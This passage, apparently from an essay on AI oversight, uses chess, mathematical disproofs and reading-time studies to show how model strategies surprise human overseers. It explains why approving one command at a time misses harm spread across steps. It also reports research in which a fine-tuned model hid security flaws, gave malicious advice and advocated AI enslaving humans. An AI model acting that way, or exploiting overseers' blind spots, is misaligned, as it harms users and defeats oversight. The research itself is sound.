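One of the puzzles shows how seeing a move differs from recognising a plan. The grandmaster developed a bishop to the natural square e3. AlphaZero put it on g5 instead, let a black pawn chase it away, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the shelter around Black's king, so the detour is useful even though it looks pointless. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced.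 Chess players have long known how to provoke weaknesses and sacrifice queens, but the grandmaster missed this way of combining the two.

Some of what a program uses may not match any human idea. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. Its early layers represented human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers, which drive its better play.

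### A surprise that anyone could check

In one mathematical case, verifying a result was much easier than foreseeing or understanding it. On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture on X. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reports that he found it using the company's language model Fable 5.

The conjecture is about maps that use polynomial formulas to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks a tiny region around each point. If the determinant is a constant other than zero, the map never sends two points that are close enough together to the same place. The conjecture was that it then never sends any two points to the same place, however far apart they are, and that another polynomial map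 can undo it. The counterexample takes three numbers to three numbers:

F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),  y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),  2x − 3x²y − x³z )

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, as the conjecture requires, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Checking the determinant takes a little calculus, but checking the three points takes only school arithmetic. For the second point, for example, the last formula gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

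In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao concludes that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map. The determinant of a map like this could have terms of degree up to 18, so 1,329 coefficients must all be zero for it to be constant. (The post prints 1,299, an arithmetic slip.) The map consists of three polynomials in three variables, and a polynomial of degree seven has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so there are far more conditions than free choices.

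Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the map with Isabelle, a program that tests every step of a proof, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement. Understanding came afterwards, with a geometric explanation that Tao posted a day later. It starts from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them can serve as the linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same product. This is why three points land in the same place. But one step of the construction works only for a particular choice, and Tao has a calculation showing that it works but no fully satisfying geometric reason why.

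The check could settle the matter because the conjecture stated exactly what a counterexample had to do. Few practical plans come with such exact criteria. Someone in the 11th century could run an air conditioner and verify that it cooled the room, but would not think to test for a slow leak of poisonous refrigerant.

### When does failing to foresee matter?

Whether an overseer must foresee a plan depends largely on whether anyone checks the plan before it takes effect. Suppose a fraction h of a model's plans are harmful, and each harmful plan that goes ahead causes a loss of L. If the model acts before anyone checks, the overseer has to rely on rules written beforehand, which stop only the harmful plans that somebody foresaw. If somebody foresaw a fraction f of the harmful plans, the average loss per plan is h(1 − f)L.

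If the overseer instead checks every plan before use, at a cost of c per plan, and misses a share m of the harmful ones, the average cost is c + hmL. Checking first is then cheaper whenever

c < hL(1 − f − m).

Suppose, for illustration, that one plan in a thousand is harmful and each harmful plan costs £100,000. If the overseer foresees half of the harmful plans and would miss a tenth of them on inspection, checking is worthwhile at up to £40 a plan. The expected cost of checking first does not depend on how many harmful plans the overseer foresees, so if the checks are good, an overseer who foresees none does no worse than one who foresees many. But if the overseer in this example would miss half of the harmful plans on inspection, as may happen when only a specialist could see the harm, checking is not worth paying for.

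Foresight matters much more when a model acts on its own, such as when it runs commands on a company's computers overnight. The overseer may understand in the morning exactly what the commands did, but by then can only try to undo them, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. Approving each command separately helps only if the harm is visible in a single command. An overseer who approved AlphaZero's moves one at a time would have seen a bishop go to g5 and come back to e3, with no reason to object to either move.

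## How far do model and human expectations differ when measured?

Like a reader, an overseer who approves a model's actions one at a time expects something at each step and then sees what comes next. Psychologists have measured readers' expectations since the 1950s and have compared them with language models' probabilities for about two decades, so most measurements of p against q are about single words. In a smaller and newer group of experiments, people predict how a chatbot will behave.

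The reading studies use human-written text, such as short stories, newspaper editorials and textbook passages. A perfect imitator would produce the same kind of text, so if readers find ordinary human writing more surprising than a network does, they would also find the imitator's outputs more surprising.

### Estimating what a reader expects

The oldest method is the cloze task, a fill-in-the-blank test. People see the start of a sentence, such as "I purchased a", and supply the next word. If 12 of 40 people write "car", the researcher estimates the probability of "car" as 30%.

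This works only for likely words. Oh and Linzen give an example in which the next word is "Carrington", the name of an astronomer. They compare Llama 3's five most probable next words with the five most frequent completions from 41 people. Llama 3 assigned high probabilities to the names of astronomers, including Carrington. But 41 responses are too few to estimate the probability of a name that few of those people know. A word that one person writes gets an estimate of 2.4%, or 5.4 bits of surprisal, and a word that nobody writes gets zero. The true probability of that missing word might be one in a million or 7%, since 41 people would all miss a 7% word about one time in twenty. Oh and Linzen say that comparing two improbable words reliably would take many millions of participants.

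The weakness matters because a change in surprisal depends on the ratio between the two probabilities. Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* that raising a probability from 0.0001 to 0.0099 changes surprisal as much as raising it from 0.01 to 0.99. Both are 99-fold increases, which lower surprisal by 6.6 bits. A cloze test of ordinary size can measure the second change but not the first.

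Reading times can avoid this problem. In self-paced reading, a person presses a key to reveal each word, and a computer records the time between presses. In eye tracking, a camera records how long the eyes rest on each word. People read expected words faster, and surprisal theory holds that the extra time a word takes is proportional to its surprisal for the reader. If so, an improbable word measurably slows reading even when nobody would have written it in a blank.

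Surprising words slow readers only slightly. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, cite an estimate that each extra bit of surprisal under GPT-2, a language model from 2019, adds roughly two milliseconds to reading time. Researchers therefore need many readers and many words to measure the effect. They first predict reading times from simple features such as a word's length and frequency, then add a model's surprisals and see how much the prediction improves. That improvement is the model's "fit" to the readers.

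### Better predictors, worse matches

Models that predicted text better also fitted reading times better until about 2022, when the relation reversed. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, tested 17 models from three families, with between 124 million and 66 billion parameters. The reading times came from 181 people who read stories at their own pace and from eye-tracking of 10 people who read editorials. In every family, the fit got worse with each increase in model size.

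The two findings are compatible, because the earlier studies used much weaker models. Oh and Linzen plotted fit against prediction accuracy for a wide range of models and found that fit rose and then fell as accuracy improved. A network that gets better at predicting text becomes more like a human reader up to a point, after which it predicts words that readers don't.

Names stood out among the errors. Large models predicted them easily, so the statistical formula underestimated how long readers would spend on them. For example, a large model gives "Presley" a probability close to 1 after "Elvis". The pattern was similar for other nouns and for adjectives. For those words, the largest models' average surprisal was typically more than 2 bits below the smallest models', which means that they gave the actual word over four times the probability.

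Oh and Schuler also mention a different reason people read names slowly. A name brings associations to mind, and retrieving them takes time. That would delay even a reader who knew which name was coming, so some of the extra time spent on names is probably not due to surprise.

Word frequency explains much of the pattern. Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, used four families of models and four collections of reading times, and sorted the words into five equal groups by frequency. In all four collections, greater model size worsened the fit to reading times most for the rarest fifth of words. The researchers also followed one family, Pythia, through its training. For roughly the first 2 billion tokens, models of every size made similar predictions and their fit to reading times improved. After that, the larger models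 kept getting better at predicting rare words while the smaller ones slowed down, and the fit declined, most steeply for the large models.

Two billion tokens are about 1.5 billion words. That is more than a person who only converses would take in by age 60, but less than the imaginary nonstop reader would. So the networks most resembled human readers when they had processed a roughly human amount of text. This may be partly a coincidence, since people and networks learn different amounts from the same text, but it is what one would expect if training corpus size drives the gap.

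Differences in memory for the current text also contribute to the gap. Oh and Linzen describe experiments with repeated passages, in which language models gave the repeated words a probability close to one, while people predicted them much less accurately. An overseer on page 40 of a record of a model's actions may likewise be surprised by a step that follows directly from something on page 2, because they have forgotten it and not because they lack specialist knowledge.

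### The same person as expert and novice

The studies so far average over readers, so they can't show how surprise depends on who is reading, but the Potsdam Textbook Corpus (*PoTeC*) can. Jakobi, Kern and colleagues (2024) recorded the eye movements of 75 native German speakers, 32 of them physics students and 43 biology students, as they read 12 passages from undergraduate textbooks. Six passages were about physics and six about biology, and they averaged 158 words. Each student therefore read half of them as a relative expert and half as a relative novice. A generally slow reader is slow in both halves, which makes the effect of knowledge easier to isolate.

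The novices were not complete outsiders. *Expert-adapted language models improve the fit to reading times* (Škrjanec, Broy and Demberg, 2023) reports the students' scores on multiple-choice questions.

| Questions | Biology students | Physics students |
|---|---|---|
| Background knowledge of biology | 76% | 61% |
| Understanding of the biology passages | 53% | 39% |
| Background knowledge of physics | 51% | 63% |
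| Understanding of the physics passages | 25% | 33% |

The gap between a beekeeper's and an orchard owner's knowledge of bees is probably much wider than the gap between a biology student's and a physics student's knowledge of biology. The corpus is therefore likely to understate the difference between a specialist and an ordinary overseer. The students also scored lower on understanding outside their field, even though they had just read the passages at their own speed, so seeing the text did not make up for their missing background.

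*Language models that match reader experience are better predictors of reading times* (Škrjanec and Demberg, 2026; first appeared online in October 2025) used three measures of reading time. First-pass time is how long the eyes stay on a word before leaving it for the first time. Go-past time also includes any time spent looking back at earlier words before moving on. Total time is all the time spent on the word, including later returns. Experts were faster by 11, 23 and 81 milliseconds per word respectively, or about 4%, 6% and 16% of the typical times in the study's regressions. The differences were larger for technical terms, where the regressions put experts' total time about 20% lower, compared with about 10% lower for common words.

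To find out whether expectations explain these differences, the 2023 study trained two copies of a German GPT-2 further, one on 8.4 million words of Wikipedia articles about biology and the other on 5.8 million words about physics. Each copy stood in for students of that subject. On the biology passages, average surprisal was about 4.7 bits per token for the biology copy and about 5.0 for the physics copy. On the physics passages, it was 4.4 for the physics copy and 4.7 for the biology copy. A gap of 0.3 bits per token adds up to nearly 50 bits over a 158-word passage, even at one token per word.

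The specialised surprisals had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the original GPT-2, so Škrjanec and colleagues tested only the part that the original model could not account for. This remainder still improved the prediction of both first-pass and total reading time. Each extra unit of it was associated with about 1% more reading time, compared with 2% to 3% for each unit of general surprisal. The effect was strongest when experts read technical terms from their own field.

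The later study made a more telling comparison by matching networks to people in two ways. Text matching used a biology network's surprisals for everyone who read a biology passage. Reader matching used a physics network's surprisals for a physics student, even when the student was reading biology. The next table reports fit as the gain in log-likelihood from adding surprisal to the formula. A larger gain means that adding surprisal raises the probability of the recorded reading times more.

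| Reading measure | Time experts saved per word | Fit of the general network | Fit with text matching | Fit with reader matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-pass time | 11 ms | 77 | 84 | 86 |
| Go-past time | 23 ms | 111 | 115 | 155 |
| Total time | 81 ms | 141 | 145 | 176 |

Reader matching fit all three reading-time measures better than the general network did. It also fit go-past and total time clearly better than text matching did, but the two were indistinguishable on first-pass time.

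Text matching uses the network trained on the text's field, which is like using p within a niche. Reader matching uses the network trained on the reader's field, which is like using the person's own q. The two choose different networks only when someone reads outside their field. When a physics student read about biology, the physics network predicted the text worse than the biology network did, but it predicted the student's reading better. The formula already accounted for experts reading faster overall and for their extra advantage on technical terms, so the improvement came from finer differences in which words were hard for which readers.

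The improvement is reliable but very small per word, since it is spread over at least 100,000 recorded times per measure. The comparison also slightly favours reader matching, because Škrjanec and Demberg chose the amount of extra training that gave reader matching its best fit. This probably matters little, because the fit with text matching hardly changed with training.

More specialist training did not always improve the fit to students. When all of a network's parameters were adjusted, the fit peaked after about 256 to 1,024 rounds of training and then fell, although the network kept getting better at predicting text in its field. The general studies showed the same rise and fall on a larger scale.

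Reader matching helped most on the late measures, which include time spent rereading earlier text. People reread when they have trouble fitting a word into what came before, so these measures may reflect difficulty in understanding the word (recognising, in the terms used for overseers) as much as failure to predict it (foreseeing).

### How much of slow reading is surprise?

Three results from 2026 make it harder to treat reading times as a measure of what people expect. The first concerns n-gram models, which predict a word only from the few words before it. In *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, Michaelov and Levy (2026) counted word sequences in six large collections of text. Surprisals based on single words or pairs correlated with reading times better than surprisals based on longer sequences. They then examined three families of neural networks at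 many stages of training, and the networks whose predictions most resembled those of n-gram models also had the closest correlation with reading times.

Michaelov and Levy attribute this to timing. The eyes usually leave a word within 250 milliseconds, and the brain has to start preparing the movement well before that. At that moment the reader may have identified the preceding words but not yet worked out what they mean together. If this is right, large models may fit poorly only because the eyes move on before most of a person's knowledge can affect them, so the poor fit is not by itself evidence that the models expect things that people don't.

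A slower brain signal, the N400, supports that interpretation. It is an electrical response that occurs about 300 to 500 milliseconds after a person encounters a word, and it is usually stronger for less predictable words. Michaelov and Bergen (2026), in *Better Language Models Better Model the N400, but not Reading Time*, compared the Pythia models with N400 data from nine earlier studies and reading times from four. After the first 2 billion tokens of training, larger models and models with more training fitted reading times worse, as in earlier work. But they fitted the N400 better, so by this measure models still become more like people as they get better at prediction.

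This is good evidence that not every measure of human expectation diverges from the best models. It is weaker evidence that human expectations match those models' predictions, because fit measures whether the two surprisals rise and fall together, not whether they are equal. Suppose that readers gave every word in a test one hundredth of the probability that the model gave it. Each word would then carry 6.6 more bits of surprisal for the readers than for the model, but the fit would still be perfect because a regression would absorb the constant difference. The same is true of fit to reading times. None of these studies measures D(p||q) for human readers, so they can show where expectations differ but not by how many bits.

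The remaining complication is garden-path sentences, which initially mislead the reader. An example is "The girl fed the lamb was upset because she asked for beef." Most people first think the girl is feeding the lamb, then have to reinterpret the sentence at "was", because somebody fed the lamb to the girl. Timkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which people took over 300 milliseconds longer to read "was" and the next two words than in a version beginning "The girl who was fed the lamb". GPT-2's surprisal over those words was only about 4 bits higher. At two milliseconds per bit, that predicts a delay of about 8 milliseconds, nearly 40 times too small.

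One possible reason is that networks can keep several interpretations of a sentence open while people settle on one. Timkey and colleagues tested this with a network that explicitly tracks grammatical interpretations, limiting how many it could keep, from 1,000 down to 1. Lower limits increased the predicted delay, but it remained far too small, even when they removed the correct interpretation. They conclude that people probably do something besides prediction, such as reworking the sentence's structure, and that this takes most of the time.

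Yoshida and colleagues reached a different result. They trained GPT-2 further on people's reading times for garden-path sentences until its surprisals predicted the delays. The adjusted network also predicted the delays in sentences it had not trained on, and it fitted ordinary reading slightly better than before. Surprise could therefore still explain the delays, if people give these words much lower probabilities than standard models do. Yoshida and colleagues ask what evidence could then refute surprisal theory. Their method could not, however, reproduce delays that probably come from the strain on memory.

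At two milliseconds per bit, explaining the 300-millisecond delay by surprise alone would require 150 bits of extra surprisal, or odds of about 1 in 10⁴⁵. That seems too extreme for a reader who makes sense of the sentence a moment later. Either the rate is different for such sentences or something other than surprise causes much of the delay. In both cases, converting milliseconds into an overseer's q depends on a disputed theory.

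These problems affect the Potsdam results less than the others, because the same people read passages that differ mainly in whether they come from the reader's own field. The results support the modest conclusion that what surprises a reader depends on the reader's specialty as well as on the text.

### From words to strategies

Even when measured well, surprise at individual words is only indirect evidence of how surprising a strategy is. At two milliseconds per bit, the orchard owner's 10 bits of surprise at the newspaper remedy, spread over a hundred words of advice, would slow each word by only 0.2 milliseconds, which no reading study could detect in one person. Conversely, a patient who expected the doctor to choose an antibiotic may still slow down at the word "clarithromycin".

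More direct evidence comes from asking people what a system will do and then checking. The chess study with four grandmasters did this for individual moves. In the closest experiments on language models, people predict a chatbot's character from its system prompt, the instructions it receives before a conversation begins.

### Predicting a chatbot's character

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, asked online participants to write a system prompt for an emotional-support chatbot and to predict how strongly the chatbot would show traits such as empathy, formality and sycophancy (flattering and agreeing too readily). The participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the study could analyse.

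Whether people's expectations of the chatbot were wrong depends on how the study scored them. The chatbot ran on Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta. For each trait, the researchers had the model answer questions under opposite instructions, such as to be compassionate or detached. They averaged the model's internal activity under each kind of instruction and took the difference as the trait's direction. A prompt's score was how far the model's activity at the end of the prompt pointed in that direction.

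The study compared people's predictions with a prediction taken from inside the network, and did not count how often the finished chatbots flattered anyone. The researchers checked that the answers used to build each direction showed the trait, but a direction that separates extreme instructions may work less well on the milder prompts that people write for themselves. The result shows that users could not anticipate the internal scores, but is weaker evidence that they could not anticipate the behaviour.

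In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (May 2026), participants first predicted a chatbot's behaviour from its system prompt alone. Their typical error against the study's behavioural scores was 0.6 to 0.7, and it grew after they read the chatbot's answers. Participants who saw a chart of the model's internal activity did better, and they improved most when the chart followed the conversation over several turns.

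Seeing a sample of typical outputs did not help people in this experiment, which matters for oversight because many people would expect to learn a model's habits by using it. One explanation is that behaviour changes during a conversation. The scores varied more from turn to turn when the chatbot played a role, and the study suggests that this makes it harder for users to form an accurate picture. But the experiment again counts people as wrong when they disagree with a computed score. If the chart shows information close to what the score measures, seeing it gives people an advantage that may not carry over to predicting what the chatbot will say.

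An earlier experiment used right and wrong answers, which are easier to interpret. In 2024, Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan collected about 19,000 examples of how people generalise from a model's answers. Participants saw whether a model had answered one question correctly and judged whether it would get another right. Their judgements followed consistent patterns, but the models' successes and failures did not always fit them. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people would choose to give them. Those models are now far out of date, so the finding is better evidence about how people generalise than about how reliable current models are.

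Experts in machine learning can also fail to anticipate how a model will behave. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained a model on examples in which it wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by giving malicious advice and saying that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Experts surveyed before publication found the result highly unexpected.

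That survey does not give a value for q, because being surprised by a result is different from having written down its probability beforehand. The model had also been trained further, so this was not plain imitation. But little of its output was new to the corpus, since people have written a lot of insecure code and many stories about machines that want to rule the world. The experts knew both kinds of text well, but did not expect that training a model on insecure code would make it talk like the machines in those stories.

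## How does a method that is ordinary in one field surprise people in another?

The experts who failed to predict emergent misalignment were familiar with both kinds of text it drew on. Surprise can also come from a method that one group of specialists uses routinely and another has never had a reason to learn. The best-documented case comes from mathematics. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a 1946 conjecture about points in a plane. Algebraic number theorists, who study extensions of the ordinary whole numbers and fractions, knew the main tools well, but it was a great surprise that those tools applied to distances in a plane.

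### The unit distance conjecture

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs. A square grid gives about 2n, because most points have four neighbours at that distance and each pair contains two points. Erdős found a finer grid that gives n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. As n grows, C/log log n shrinks towards zero, so the count grows only slightly faster than n.

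Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, so that the exponent always approaches 1 as n grows. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, has an exponent of 4/3. The model's proof gives arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, for some fixed δ greater than zero and infinitely many n. The original proof gives no value for δ, but OpenAI reports that Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, has shown that 0.014 works.

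The problem had received plenty of attention. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter version of the proof, followed by signed comments from each of the nine mathematicians. Noga Alon, a leading combinatorialist, believes that everyone working in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. Erdős returned to it many times and eventually offered $500 for a proof or a disproof.

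### Why the grid falls short

Suppose all the points have whole-number coordinates. Two points that differ by a across and b up are √(a² + b²) apart. There are 32 ways to choose whole numbers a and b so that a² + b² = 1,105, counting different signs and orders separately. A point well inside a large grid therefore has 32 others at a distance of √1,105, or about 33. Dividing every coordinate by √1,105 puts those 32 points exactly one unit away.

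The number 32 comes from factorisation. Mathematicians can treat the point (a, b) as the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. When a and b are whole numbers, these are the Gaussian integers. Some ordinary primes have factors among them:

- 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i)
- 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i)
- 17 = (4 + i)(4 − i)

Since 1,105 = 5 × 13 × 17, multiplying one factor from each line together always gives a number a + bi with a² + b² = 1,105. There are eight ways to choose the factors, and rotating each product by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees gives 32 such numbers.

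Each further prime of this kind doubles the number of neighbours but also multiplies a² + b² by that prime, and the next ones are 29, 37 and 41. The grid has to be wider than the distance, so the number of points has to grow by about the same factor. Each doubling therefore requires multiplying the number of points by a larger factor than the last, and the number of neighbours grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. If each doubling always required the same factor, say 1,024 times as many points, the number of neighbours would grow as n^0.1 and the conjecture would be false.

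### Fixed primes in growing fields

The model's construction makes the cost of a doubling constant. It keeps the primes the same and changes the number system.

The Gaussian integers belong to a number field, a system that extends the fractions with the roots of some polynomial, in this case i. The degree of a field is the number of fractions needed to specify one of its numbers. This field has degree 2 because each of its numbers has the form a + bi, where a and b are fractions.

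In a field of higher degree, a prime can break into more factors, so there are more choices without using larger primes. Among the Gaussian integers, 101 is (10 + i)(10 − i), so there is one choice between two factors. In a suitable field of degree 2f, 101 breaks into f pairs, so there are f choices and at least 2^f combinations. Strictly, these factors are ideals, which stand in for ordinary factors in systems where a number can factorise in more than one way.

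The construction still has to turn these numbers into points in a plane. The number 1 + √2 has a twin, 1 − √2, that satisfies the same polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients. In the same way, each number in a suitable field of degree 2f has f positions in the plane, ignoring mirror images. The construction uses fields where, if a number is one unit from the origin in one position, it is one unit from the origin in all of them. I will call such a number a unit step.

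The construction takes all the numbers, with a fixed denominator, whose f positions all lie within a fixed radius. Adding a unit step to a number moves each of its positions by exactly one unit, so the new positions lie within a slightly larger radius. Finally, the construction keeps only one position for each number, which gives a set of points in a plane, many of them exactly one unit apart.

Raising f by one now multiplies both the number of points and the number of unit steps by roughly fixed factors, as long as two kinds of loss stay limited. Numbers in larger fields tend to be sparser, so fewer of them fit within the radius. Some combinations of factors also don't correspond to an actual number. In most sequences of fields, these losses would exceed the gain. An infinite class field tower is an endless sequence of fields, each containing the one before, in which the losses grow only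 by a fixed factor for each step in degree, so a large enough supply of choices can outweigh them.

The model used several fixed primes to supply enough choices. After reading its proof, Sawin saw that a single prime would be enough if it appeared many times, and the short version uses only the prime 101. That version is simple but very wasteful, giving an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. This still refutes the conjecture, because the excess over 1 stays fixed while C/log log n shrinks to zero as n grows.

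### Which parts were new?

Much of the construction had already been published. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed in 1964 that infinite class field towers exist. The construction also needs primes that split completely in every field of the tower, and in 2021 Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna published towers with infinitely many such primes. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar way of producing numbers from small primes in 2007, for a different purpose.

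Mathematicians had even used the towers to arrange points. Hendrik Lenstra built error-correcting codes from them in the 1980s, and others used them to pack spheres. But codes and sphere packings are high-dimensional subjects, so a high-dimensional set of numbers is a more obvious tool for them than for a question about a flat plane.

Alon and colleagues say the main novelty is in two lemmas. One turns a high-dimensional lattice with many unit steps into a set of points in the plane, and the other supplies the unit steps. People had already counted unit steps in a fixed field, but the model let the degree of the field grow without limit. So the disproof was a new result, unlike the answers to some other Erdős problems, which turned out to be in the literature already.

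Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine, points out that the model's write-up did not properly cite the closely related work. Victor Wang, another of the nine, thinks the model's written reasoning probably shows that it used the work of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna.

The proof's ingredients are typical of algebraic number theory, but the proof as a whole is not typical. Before May 2026, a text that stated the unit distance conjecture would hardly ever have gone on to refute it with a class field tower. Nobody has measured the probability a base model would assign to that strategy, but it is surely tiny. OpenAI also describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model, so it was not purely imitating text. The case still shows how much familiar methods can surprise people when they are used in an unfamiliar field.

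### Why did specialists miss it?

Thomas Bloom, another of the nine, lists four conditions that a good mathematician would have had to meet:

1. Spend a lot of time on the unit distance conjecture.
2. Seriously try to disprove it, although Erdős had often said he believed it.
3. Think it worthwhile to extend the grid construction to other number fields, and put in the time.
4. Know enough class field theory to see that existing results could supply the right tower.

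Many people met the first condition, but few met the second. Gowers, a Fields medallist, had thought about the problem a little and never considered trying to disprove it. The unit distance conjecture would imply another of Erdős's conjectures, about how many different distances n points must have. Larry Guth and Nets Katz had proved that other conjecture almost completely, so Gowers assumed that the unit distance conjecture would eventually be proved too. Newer evidence also supported it. Morrison notes in *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false* that a 2025 result had established a similar limit for most other ways of measuring distance.

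The third condition was harder to meet than it looks because the obvious first attempt is misleading. Sawin explains that someone extending Erdős's grid would naturally pick one larger field and then use more and more primes, as Erdős did. But to a first approximation, the number of prime factors below a given size follows the same law in every field. The calculation therefore gives Erdős's bound again for any field, with "no indication that the choice of field matters", so a careful person would have had a good reason to stop there.

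Jacob Tsimerman got further. At a colleague's suggestion, he had looked for a counterexample using a varying family of fields whose degree stayed bounded. He also thought of letting the degree grow, which was the decisive change, but judged it unlikely to be worth the effort. He describes it as a frightening thing to attempt, which takes a lot of time and often fails. It requires many choices, such as how large the primes should be and how completely they should split.

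Wood believes that if the nine had been brought together a month earlier, and had spent as long looking for a counterexample as they later spent on the model's proof, they would have found one. Tsimerman's attempt makes this plausible, although he warns that a finished proof always looks more obvious than it was. A bigger difficulty is that people knew whom to bring together only after seeing the answer. OpenAI asked Daniel Litt to check the proof because he knew about class field towers, though he had little experience of the problem itself. Wood and Arul Shankar had never come across it. Wood accepts that, without the model's proof, nobody would have had a particular reason to assemble such a group.

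Shankar, a number theorist, calls the argument a very "human" but extremely ingenious proof. Number theorists in some areas routinely hold a prime fixed and vary the number field, though he says that using a tower of fields in this way is much less common. His view is compatible with the general surprise, because Alon was surprised that the conjecture was false, while Shankar was judging the method by the standards of number theory.

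People from that field could also check the proof much more easily. Litt quickly convinced himself it was correct, and Wang says the short version needs only the algebraic number theory taught in a first or second graduate course. Gowers, who knew the problem better than several of the checkers, says he lacks the background to assess the disproof in detail.

Bloom came closest to forecasting the result. On April 16, he put the conjecture on a list of the top ten Erdős problems, and he believed that AI would eventually make progress on at least a couple of them. He did not expect this to happen a month later. He was less surprised when he learned that the result was a counterexample, and less surprised still when he saw that it generalised Erdős's own construction.

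### How many hints would an expert have needed?

Gowers proposes a way to measure how far a proof lies from what experts already know. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. By analogy, Gowers and three colleagues speak informally of "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts", the length of the shortest series of hints from which experts could rebuild a proof. Anything the experts already know, or can work out unaided, adds nothing to this length.

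Measuring a hint by its length has two problems. An expert could find a short hint by trying every possibility, and a 10-bit hint has only 1,024. Gowers therefore also wants to count the time that experts would need. Some hints are also short but very surprising, so their length alone understates their value.

For the unit distance proof, he suggests three hints:

1. Look for a counterexample.
2. Take the best known construction and generalise it.
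3. Try number fields of increasing degree, but keep the size of the primes bounded.

Sawin supplied the third hint and thought it would help a lot, though probably not enough to make the rest a routine exercise. Gowers says the first hint, to look for a disproof, would have given him more than one bit of information, even though the only alternative is to look for a proof, because he thought the conjecture very unlikely to be false.

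This adjustment is surprisal again. The most efficient code gives an option of probability q a label about log₂(1/q) bits long, so a hint book written around one expert's expectations would make each hint as long as its surprisal for that expert. The same hint would have different lengths for people with different expectations. The probabilities below are invented, and each assumes that the expert has already seen the hints above it.

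| Hint | Geometer's probability | Bits | Number theorist's probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look for a counterexample | 1 in 50 | 5.6 | 1 in 2 | 1.0 |
| Generalise the grid | 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 1 in 4 | 2.0 |
| Let the degree grow, keep the primes bounded | 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 1 in 50 | 5.6 |
| All three | 1 in 5 million | 22.3 | 1 in 400 | 8.6 |

The number theorist's total is much smaller, but even a 1 in 400 chance is low for someone with other work to do. The geometer would also need more help after the third hint, because rebuilding the proof requires class field theory. So "modulo experts" doesn't specify which experts, and the choice can change the result a great deal.

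Gowers guesses that the full series of hints for this proof would be fairly short, and that the Guth–Katz proof would have needed a longer one because it made several surprising connections. He calls this wild speculation, but it fits his reaction to the news. He first misheard it as a proof of the conjecture and spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be finished. The next morning he was relieved to learn it was a disproof, which he could more easily imagine a machine finding by trying many things. He did not expect the relief to last, and bet that AI would soon solve problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than expected.

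### Undiscovered public knowledge

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, described what he called undiscovered public knowledge. Two published facts can imply a third that nobody knows, because nobody has connected them. In his best-known example, one set of papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous. Another set reported that the blood of people with Raynaud's syndrome, which makes the fingers cold and numb, is often unusually viscous. The two groups of researchers hardly cited each other. Swanson inferred from their combined findings that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

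Such gaps are likely to be common, because pairs of specialties far outnumber specialties. A thousand specialties form 499,500 pairs. If a hundred people each know a different specialty and all talk to one another, they cover 4,950 pairs, or about 1%. A model trained on writing from all thousand specialties has training data on both sides of every pair, though it may not connect them.

The unit distance disproof fits Swanson's description only in part. In his medical example, anyone who read both sets of papers could have made the connection in a sentence. Tsimerman knew both the problem and the number theory and still gave up, because the connection took new lemmas and a long search for the right way to set it up. Litt suggests that a famous problem might have a fairly short solution that nobody has found because its specialists are unfamiliar with the field with the right ideas, which is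 Swanson's explanation, or because they have settled on a wrong belief about the answer. Both reasons seem to have applied to the unit distance problem.

Models also divide their effort differently from mathematicians. Litt observes that mathematicians choose a few questions and try to understand them deeply, whereas the best autonomous AI mathematics so far had come from running models through whole lists of problems. OpenAI found the disproof while testing its model on a collection of Erdős problems. Shankar read the model's written reasoning and noticed that most of it tried to build a counterexample. The model moved quickly through ideas from many areas, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one. Wood warns that the success does not show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong.

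### A way round an airline's rule

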